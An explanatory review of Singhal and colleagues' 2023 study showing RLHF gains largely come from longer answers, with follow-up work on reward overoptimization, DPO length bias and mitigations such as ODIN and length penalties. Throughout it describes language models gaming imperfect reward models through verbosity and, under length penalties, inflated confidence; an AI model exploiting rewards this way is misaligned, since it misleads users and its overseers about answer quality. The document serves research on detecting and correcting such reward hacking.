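# Reception and follow-up of Prasann Singhal's work on response length in RLHF

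## What did the paper find, and how was it received?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers widely use to make language models more helpful, trains models on judgements about which of two answers is better. By 2023 several research groups had noticed that it also made models write longer answers, and most of them attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. In October 2023 Prasann Singhal, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, and three co-authors asked how much of the measured improvement came from the extra length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported that longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward on two of their three datasets, and that a reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from preferences.

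### How RLHF works

Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, the supervised fine-tuned or SFT model. Developers then collect preference pairs: a prompt x with two answers, one marked as better. From these pairs they train a reward model R, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe, and the one Singhal and colleagues followed, is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

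P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

The chance that an answer is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula has no term for length, but R can still depend on length. If longer answers won more often in the data, a score that rises with length will fit better than one that doesn't depend on it.

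In the second stage the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring kind more likely. What PPO maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the SFT model, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that shift. Without this penalty, the policy can start producing badly written text that still gets a high reward.

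### The experiments

All the policies were versions of Llama-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. To fit the work onto two graphics processors per run, the authors used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They chose three public datasets on helpfulness, each with a different source of preferences:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, with labels from human annotators.
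- Stack has technical questions from StackExchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one, and the authors used 100,000 pairs.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies in multi-turn conversations. Here the labels are synthetic: a model writes both replies, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse.

Singhal and coauthors evaluated models on reward and on "simulated preferences" from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit in which twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models of the time, choose between two answers. A model's win rate is the share of choices that go to its answers. Each comparison used 500 prompts held out of training, so the sampling error on a win rate is roughly two percentage points.

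As earlier groups had reported, PPO made answers longer. The average length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230 on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and from 203 to 257 on Stack. Reward also rose on all three datasets.

### Comparing answers of equal length

To separate reward gained through longer answers from other gains, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers, to get the non-length reward gain. Suppose a policy's 100-token and 200-token answers score the same as before training, but the policy now writes more of the 200-token ones. Total reward rises because the longer answers score higher, but the non-length reward gain is zero.

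| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a tripled KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, PPO raised the reward almost entirely by writing longer answers. This was less true on Stack, and Singhal et al. give two likely reasons. The SFT model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to lengthen them, and technical questions may depend more on things other than length.

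In the introduction to the published version, Singhal and colleagues go further than these numbers, writing that the improvements from PPO in two settings "disappear" when answers of similar length are compared. That is fair for WebGPT, but on RLCD more than a quarter of the gain remained. They summarize the results better in the body of the paper, where they say length shifts explain 70% to 90% of the improvement on the two datasets. In the first version, they wrote a little more mildly that "nearly all reward improvement" in two settings came from length, but the RLCD figure doesn't support that either.

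The 2.0% is also uncertain because the lengths before and after standard PPO hardly overlapped on WebGPT, leaving few answers to compare at similar lengths. The authors therefore repeated the test with λ at 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the policy closer to its starting lengths. The 15.1% from that run rests on better overlap, although it is a share of a small total gain (0.20). In both runs, most of the gain was associated with length.

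A more basic limit is that the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever comes with it. A 200-token answer usually contains more information than a 100-token one, and a reward model might be scoring that information. The authors conceded that optimising for length may be legitimate, but they worried that PPO improved so little else.

### A reward for length alone

If length explains so much of the reward, a reward made only of length ought to do well. The authors replaced the learned reward model with this formula:

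R*(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores the maximum of 1, and one of 230 scores 0.53. The content of the answer does not affect the score. PPO then ran as before, with the KL penalty in place. As a cruder comparison, Singhal and his colleagues also drew eight answers from the SFT model, with no further training, and kept the longest.

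| Win rate over the SFT model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The top two rows show the paper's most striking result. Differences of one or two points are within the noise, so by this measure a reward learned from thousands of preference labels did no better than one that only counts tokens.

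The bottom row helps test whether the length-only policy won merely because the simulated annotators, which are language models, may favour long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were even longer than the policy's, at 141 tokens against 118 and 117 against 98, yet they did no better than chance or barely better. A judge that only counted tokens would have ranked them above the policy's answers. PPO with a length reward must therefore have changed the answers in some other way that raised their win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible, because padding and repetition would move the policy far from the SFT model, so it can lengthen answers with less penalty by adding description. The runs without the penalty are consistent with this, since on WebGPT and RLCD they produced much longer answers and lower win rates.

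That explanation is a hypothesis, and there is at least one alternative. Picking the longest of eight random samples also selects samples that ran long because they went wrong, which would lower the results in the bottom row for reasons unrelated to PPO. The comparison on Stack is inconclusive because all four methods scored between 57% and 59% at nearly the same length.

The first version of the paper also compared the two PPO models directly. Singhal and colleagues reported that the length-only model won 48% of comparisons with standard PPO on WebGPT, 48% on RLCD and 43% on Stack. The first two results are close to a tie, but on Stack the learned reward clearly helped, a difference that isn't visible in the two models' near-identical scores against the SFT model. The bucket test also found the largest non-length gain on Stack, so the two results support each other.

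### Attempts to remove the effect

The authors next tried to stop answers from getting longer, first by changing PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the reward by its running average and spread, replaced overlong answers in the training batch, and added a reward term that favors answers below a set length and penalizes those above it.

On WebGPT, the first three of these cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. Reward also fell, from 0.25 to between −0.05 and −0.13, but stayed above the SFT model's −0.45. Answers barely got shorter on Stack, and on RLCD the higher KL penalty left them slightly longer than standard PPO did. Training often failed with the blunter methods. Penalizing length did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack, and dropping long answers did not raise it on Stack or RLCD. In every run that did train, answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

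The authors treat the lower reward as a drawback and as evidence of how much PPO relies on length. But it is weak evidence that the answers got worse, because if a reward model overvalues length, any fix that works will lower the reward. The win rates against standard PPO are more informative, and they are mixed. On WebGPT, reward scaling produced answers a little over half as long that still won 49% of comparisons. On RLCD, the same method won only 41%.

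PPO seemed to be exploiting a preference for length that was already in the reward models, so Singhal and his co-authors examined the preference data used to train them. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, which is a modest bias toward length. The reward models had a much stronger one. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT's reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always choosing the longer one.

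Balancing the data was the most direct remedy. For every pair in which the better answer was, say, 20 tokens longer, the authors kept one in which it was 20 tokens shorter, and they discarded the surplus. The outcome depended on the dataset:

- On Stack it worked. The correlation with length vanished, the reward model still picked the right answer 61.9% of the time, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. These beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.
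- On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to a coin toss, and the authors did not go on to PPO. Once length was gone the reward model had almost nothing left.
- On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer favoured long answers.

A second remedy added artificial pairs in which an answer to the right question, even a poor one, is preferred to a good answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and lowered it on the other two datasets, without reducing accuracy. The resulting policies were less impressive. They beat standard PPO 58% of the time on Stack with answers of the same length, but only 44% of the time on RLCD, where their answers were longer.

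Stack after balancing is the paper's only case where answers became both shorter than the starting point and better than standard PPO's. It shows that the pipeline can learn features other than length when the preference data contains them. Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models, more than PPO, were the main source of the length bias.

### What the reward models learned

The RLCD result needs explaining, since a reward model trained on balanced data should not learn to favour length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual preference pairs through five passes of reward-model training. For each pair, they subtracted the other answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference over every pass but the first. The sign of this average shows whether the model ranked the pair correctly, and its size shows how confidently.

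The reward models' confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. Their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, which was nearly always the preferred one in pairs they got right and usually the rejected one in pairs they got wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length reward gain.

Singhal and his coauthors think most preference pairs are too hard or too noisy for reward models to learn from, so a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred response, shapes the whole reward. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When they trained only on the middle band of low-confidence pairs, which should have removed the easy examples, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets.

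### Limits

In the first version, Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only open preference data and one 7B base model, and that the results might not carry over to larger closed models or to companies with better data, such as Meta with Llama 2. The later version added some checks. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle, though the team trained no policy at that scale. Direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

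The most useful check was to train a reward model on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and PPO did not make answers longer. A short refusal is often the harmless reply. PPO therefore does not lengthen answers regardless of the reward. However, the harmlessness policy's outputs "started to look strange eventually".

Singhal and his coauthors also warned that their simulated annotators might be biased towards length, so they gave more weight to the reward analysis than to win rates. The study used no human judges, so the claim that a length-only reward reproduces most of the benefit of RLHF strictly concerns what a panel of 2023 language models preferred.

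### Publication and reception

The preprint appeared on 5 October 2023. By the time a revised version appeared on 10 July 2024, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) had accepted the paper for its first meeting. COLM accepted 299 of 1,036 submissions (29%), according to Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview*. Singhal's homepage lists the paper as an "Oral Spotlight". The revision was bolder than the preprint. It dropped the limitations section, added the word "disappear", and had a new abstract that called length a factor in RLHF "much more than previously thought".

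Singhal spoke about the work at a seminar held by IST and the translation company Unbabel in November 2023, a month after the preprint, then at a linguistics seminar in Austin in February 2024 and to a reading group at the data company Scale AI that July. In December 2024 he won an Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Award from the Computing Research Association. His next paper on preference training, written with Nathan Lambert, Scott Niekum, Goyal and Durrett, focused on the part of the pipeline that he and his co-authors had found weak. *D2PO*, which also appeared at COLM 2024, extends direct preference optimization with a separate model for evaluating responses.

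Other researchers have cited the 2023 result, alongside earlier work on reward overoptimization, as evidence for the broader claim that reward models exploit spurious correlations in their training data. That is a little stronger than what Singhal and his co-authors wrote, since they left open whether the correlation with length was spurious. *ODIN* (2024), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also goes further than they did. It treats growing length as "reward hacking" from the outset, on the grounds that a wordy, well-formatted but less helpful answer can fool language models and even human evaluators into giving it a high score.

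## Is growing length a case of reward overoptimization?

Reward overoptimization means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Developers were already using it to explain long answers before Singhal and colleagues ran their experiments. OpenAI (2022) listed excessive verbosity among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, and attributed it to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". There is good evidence for the first cause, but weaker evidence for the second, which requires showing that quality fell as answers grew.

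### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization is hard to measure mainly because it is expensive to have people judge enough answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the policy's proxy score kept rising, but its gold score peaked and then fell.

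They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the initial policy by d = √KL. For best-of-n the KL divergence follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. These formulas fit the gold reward, counted from zero at the starting policy:

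- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The gold reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to its starting value of zero at d = 10. These values are chosen only for easy arithmetic, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2, which tested the formula well beyond the values of n they had used to choose it, which went up to 1,000.

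The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so they could withstand more optimization. More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the peak gold reward grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit about as well. Either way, collecting more preferences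 of the same kind is an inefficient way to postpone overoptimization. The study used no human labels, and it selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training policies.

### What each project could show

Gao and colleagues measured how far the proxy and gold scores diverged, but not which features of the answers were responsible. They mention length only as an illustration of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They describe two ways it could go wrong:

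- **Extremal:** Longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy treats longer as always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds.
- **Causal:** Informative answers tend to be long, so the proxy rewards length itself. The policy adds length without adding information.

Gao and colleagues expected mainly the extremal kind to make the gold score fall, while the causal kind would only make it rise less than the proxy score suggests. A policy can therefore exploit length without its answers getting worse. They added in a footnote that, in other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable, but they gave no figures.

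Singhal and colleagues identified length as a feature and used the non-length reward gain to estimate its share of the reward, but they had no gold reward. Their nearest substitute was the simulated win rate, which PPO improved on all three datasets. If overoptimization requires a decline in quality, they did not find it, and their policies may still have been on the rising part of the curve. They nevertheless describe their paper as a study of over-optimization in realistic, "working" settings. The COLM version doesn't cite Gao and colleagues, although later researchers often cite the two papers together.

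### Evidence from direct preference optimization

One of the later papers also has evidence that connects the two. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO). Although DPO uses no separate reward model, the trained policy still implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

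The reference is the model before preference training, and β now sets how close the policy must stay to it. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it more probable.

Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about assistant conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the trained policies wrote.

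The scoring function was the same in both tests, and only the answers changed. If DPO had simply copied a strong preference for length from the data, the scores should have tracked length in both. Instead, it seems to have learned something that fit the training pairs but generalized poorly to answers unlike them. This matches the extremal case that Gao and colleagues described.

However, part of the correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum with one term per token, and these terms are positive on average for text the policy wrote, because their expected total is the KL divergence. Longer answers will therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has learned nothing about length.

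The explanation also fits PPO less well. The 2023 reward models' scores already correlated with length on their own training pairs, so the bias existed within the training distribution, even if PPO then pushed it further.

Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence, whereas length would rise with d if it were a by-product of moving away from the starting model. A policy can evidently change a great deal, and improve, without writing more. Some policies trained with an added length penalty wrote answers about as short as those of a tightly constrained standard policy, yet moved much further from the reference model and won more comparisons.

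Park and colleagues' closest evidence of length overoptimization is a single training run on the conversation data. Standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate didn't. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, so quality may have declined somewhat even though the win rate stayed flat.

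Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the full rise and fall. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and policies with loose constraints peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't show which of those two is better.

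The results on length are less tidy:

- Penalizing length did not stop win rates from falling at high KL divergence, and may have made the fall worse. Overoptimization must therefore have other sources as well.
- The smallest model relied most on length and also overoptimized soonest, which is what one would expect if the two were linked.
- Within each model size, length explained more of the implicit reward when the policy stayed close to its starting point. Overoptimization appears at the other end, when the policy has moved far away.

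The last result is the best evidence against treating growing length and overoptimization as the same thing. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the simplest features when it has little capacity or is kept close to its starting point. On that view, length is an easy early gain, and the later decline comes from a wider set of errors. Answers may keep growing during the decline, since a smaller share of the variance doesn't mean a smaller effect on length. The per-token arithmetic could also affect this comparison.

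### How recent work classifies the two

Work from 2026 usually treats growing length and overoptimization as separate problems, though not consistently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists four manifestations of reward hacking in language models: verbosity, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), fabricated reasoning and overoptimization. It cites Singhal and colleagues for verbosity, and Gao and Rafailov with their colleagues for overoptimization. Later, it calls overoptimization the "aggregate consequence" of the other three. The second description makes more sense, because overoptimization is a pattern in the scores that a model behavior like verbosity could help to produce.

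In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert distinguishes quantitative research on overoptimization, which compares reward with distance from the starting model, from the looser observation that "overdoing" RLHF makes models worse. In his 2026 course slides, he discusses length as a matter of style, along with tone and bullet lists, rather than under either of these headings.

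Wang and colleagues also describe the extra length as padding that adds no real value. This is a stronger claim than Singhal and colleagues made, and it assumes that the growth in length is reward hacking. By the survey's own definition, reward hacking has to degrade the true objective, and an increase in length isn't enough to establish that.

### When longer answers are better

Overoptimization helps explain why a slight preference for length in the data can make the policy's answers much longer, and why further training can lengthen them without improving them. It doesn't show how much of the added length was useful. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this depends on the prompt. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" calls for more detail than a question about what gives garlic its spice. In the forum data they examined, human ratings were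 more closely related to length on some topics than on others. They also noticed in preliminary experiments that length hacking did not appear with every model and dataset.

To test the idea, they trained a reward model on WebGPT that adjusts the weight of length to the prompt, and compared the resulting policies with one trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o judged the answers:

| Reward model used in training | Average tokens | Wins against ordinary | Losses against ordinary |
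|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |

The SFT model averaged 198 tokens, so the most successful policy, at 228, kept about half of the ordinary policy's increase in length. The policy whose answers were shorter than the SFT model's did worst of the three. A judge that favours length could explain that result, but not why the 228-token policy beat the ordinary one, which wrote more. The policies differed in more than length, so the comparison can't show exactly how many of the extra tokens were useful. It does suggest that some were, and that the ordinary reward model encouraged too many.

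## Can training stop rewarding length?

Since 2024, researchers have found more dependable ways to control length than those Singhal and colleagues tried. Some change the reward model, and others penalize length during training. Most keep answers from growing, but work from 2026 suggests that this isn't enough, because a correction can overshoot, or shorten answers while making them worse in a way that nobody measured.

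### A reward model with two heads

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, called a head, that turns its internal features into a score. In *ODIN*, Lichang Chen and colleagues put two heads on the same features. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the total r_Q + r_L. Either head can help to explain why an answer won.
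- The length loss is |corr(r_Q, len)| − corr(r_L, len). It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
- The orthogonality loss is |w_Q · w_L|, the size of the dot product between the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to read different directions in the features.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the orthogonality loss without learning anything, so Chen and colleagues fix the norm of each head's weights. During training, the length head lets the model represent the preference for longer answers in the data separately from quality. They then discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward for reinforcement learning.

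They trained this reward model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and response length fell from 0.42 to below 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Balancing the WebGPT data in 2023 had lowered accuracy by about nine points.

The accuracy figures are less impressive when split by length. An ordinary reward model was right 86.8% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one. ODIN's figures were 82.4% and 45.4%, so it was still wrong more often than not when people preferred the shorter answer. This may be because the length loss uses correlations across a batch of different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still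 favour the longer answer within each pair.

Chen and colleagues plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers and looked for the best score each method reached at a given length. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B. The score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/n, so 50 is a tie. They trained the policies with PPO and with ReMax, an algorithm that needs less computation and compares the reward for each sampled answer with the reward for the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token.

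The competing policies used an ordinary reward model and had more tuning and computing power behind them. Chen and colleagues varied the KL penalty and other settings, and added two tricks:

- Reward clipping caps very high and very low rewards, so the policy gains nothing from pushing a score past the cap.
- A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token.

Both tricks helped, although clipping needed careful tuning. A stronger KL penalty limited length but lowered the score. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best scores exceeded those of the tuned baselines with both algorithms. Vicuna itself averaged 220 tokens.

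Comparing policies at the same length largely removes the judge's preference for long answers. Eight college students also rated answers from policies matched for length, and they preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested. This is reasonable evidence that the quality head gives a better training signal, but it comes from one dataset and one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also assumes that any reward correlated with length is spurious. The prompt-dependent results of Bu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that assumption.

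### A length penalty for DPO

A two-headed reward model does not help with DPO, which also lengthens answers. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues report that DPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO produced larger increases on all three. DPO's implicit reward was also less accurate than their reward models, at 57% versus 62% on WebGPT and 62% versus 70% on Stack.

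Park and colleagues added a length penalty by changing the objective from which DPO is derived. If |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, the policy should now maximize the average of

r(x, y) − α|y|

minus the usual KL penalty with strength β. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − α|y|)/β] / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

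r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and Δ for the difference between their implicit rewards. Then

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With α = 0 this is the formula that ordinary DPO fits to the recorded preferences.

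The length penalty has a plus sign because it accounts for part of a longer answer's win, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair. The weight of each pair in the gradient is one minus the probability above. Suppose the implicit rewards are equal and α is 0.01. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the weight is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs 0.5. A minus sign would swap the two weights and encourage longer answers.

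Park and colleagues tested the method with Pythia 2.8B on conversations and summaries. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

Their main result compares policies whose responses are similar in length. Loosely constrained policies trained with the penalty had higher win rates than tightly constrained ones trained without it, by nearly 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. But the tightly constrained policies are a weak baseline, because they had barely changed from the reference model. Compared with ordinary DPO at the same β, the penalty gave a similar win rate with fewer tokens.

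Results were more encouraging in one longer training run. Over two epochs on conversations, the penalized policy kept improving with little growth in length, while ordinary DPO peaked early. The penalized policy finished with a higher win rate than DPO, answers a little over half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty leaves the policy free to learn harder features, though they tested only one model size.

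### Length bias in current reward models

Later reward models have not eliminated the problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model trained to ignore length. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.47 with length on the RM-Bench benchmark, the lowest of all the methods compared. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

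Mathematics questions allow a cleaner test, because a solution can be longer without being more correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a short correct solution and an incorrect one for each of a set of school maths problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, and measured how often five reward models scored each version above the incorrect solution. A model without length bias would do equally well with both versions.

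| Accuracy, before → after the fix | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It did well when the correct solution was long, but only because it favoured length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points when the correct solution was long, because it often preferred a short wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. They tested only finished models, so this explanation is an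 inference, and some of the lost points may reflect clumsy rewriting.

The newer models also don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still had a correlation of 0.27 with length. A reward model can evidently undervalue long solutions to maths problems and still give longer answers higher scores overall.

The fix works on the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the head computes the score. Fein and colleagues average the activations for the long correct solutions, subtract the average for the short ones, and scale the result to a vector p of length one. This is the direction that separates long from short. For any new answer with activations h, they replace h with

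h − (p · h)p

which removes the component along p and leaves everything else alone. The head then scores what remains, and nobody has to retrain the reward model.

The last column of the table shows that the correction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B. For DeBERTa, it removed spurious accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 answers to held-out maths problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward, which would be a harder test of the correction.

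### Side effects of penalizing length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train policies, and found that controlling length can cause other problems. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used Skywork-Llama-8B, from the table above, as the reward model and subtracted λ points of reward per 100 tokens. They ran each value of λ with four random seeds.

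| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA tests factual knowledge without answer choices. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the damage.

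Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a penalty makes one flawed way of getting a high reward less effective, training reinforces another that tends to go with it. They suggest that the policy shortened its answers by dropping expressions of doubt, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. That fits the rise in confidence, but the rise is small next to the 15-point loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. A penalty that was too strong could also have made the answers worse.

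Chen and colleagues checked ODIN for side effects on four benchmarks, but two of them, MMLU and TruthfulQA, were multiple choice, the format in which this damage did not appear.

Researchers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy then learns to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can guarantee that a correction will work, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and varies only the starting policy. Every test score is then identical, yet training can lead to any of four outcomes:

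- quality improves and other biases stay put
- quality improves but another bias shifts
- another bias shifts and quality does not improve
- quality falls with no other shift

The proof shows that such tests can mislead, without showing how often they do.

Ruling out that the optimized policy has replaced length with another feature, such as confidence or sycophancy, therefore requires measuring both quality and such features in its answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published mitigations and found enough of this evidence for none of them. Twelve were shown to improve the policy, so the survey suggests more that the mitigations were insufficiently tested than that they failed.

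They also retested a published correction. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve of reward against length over many scored answers and subtract the curve's value from each score. An answer then scores well only if it beats others of about the same length. This raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models.

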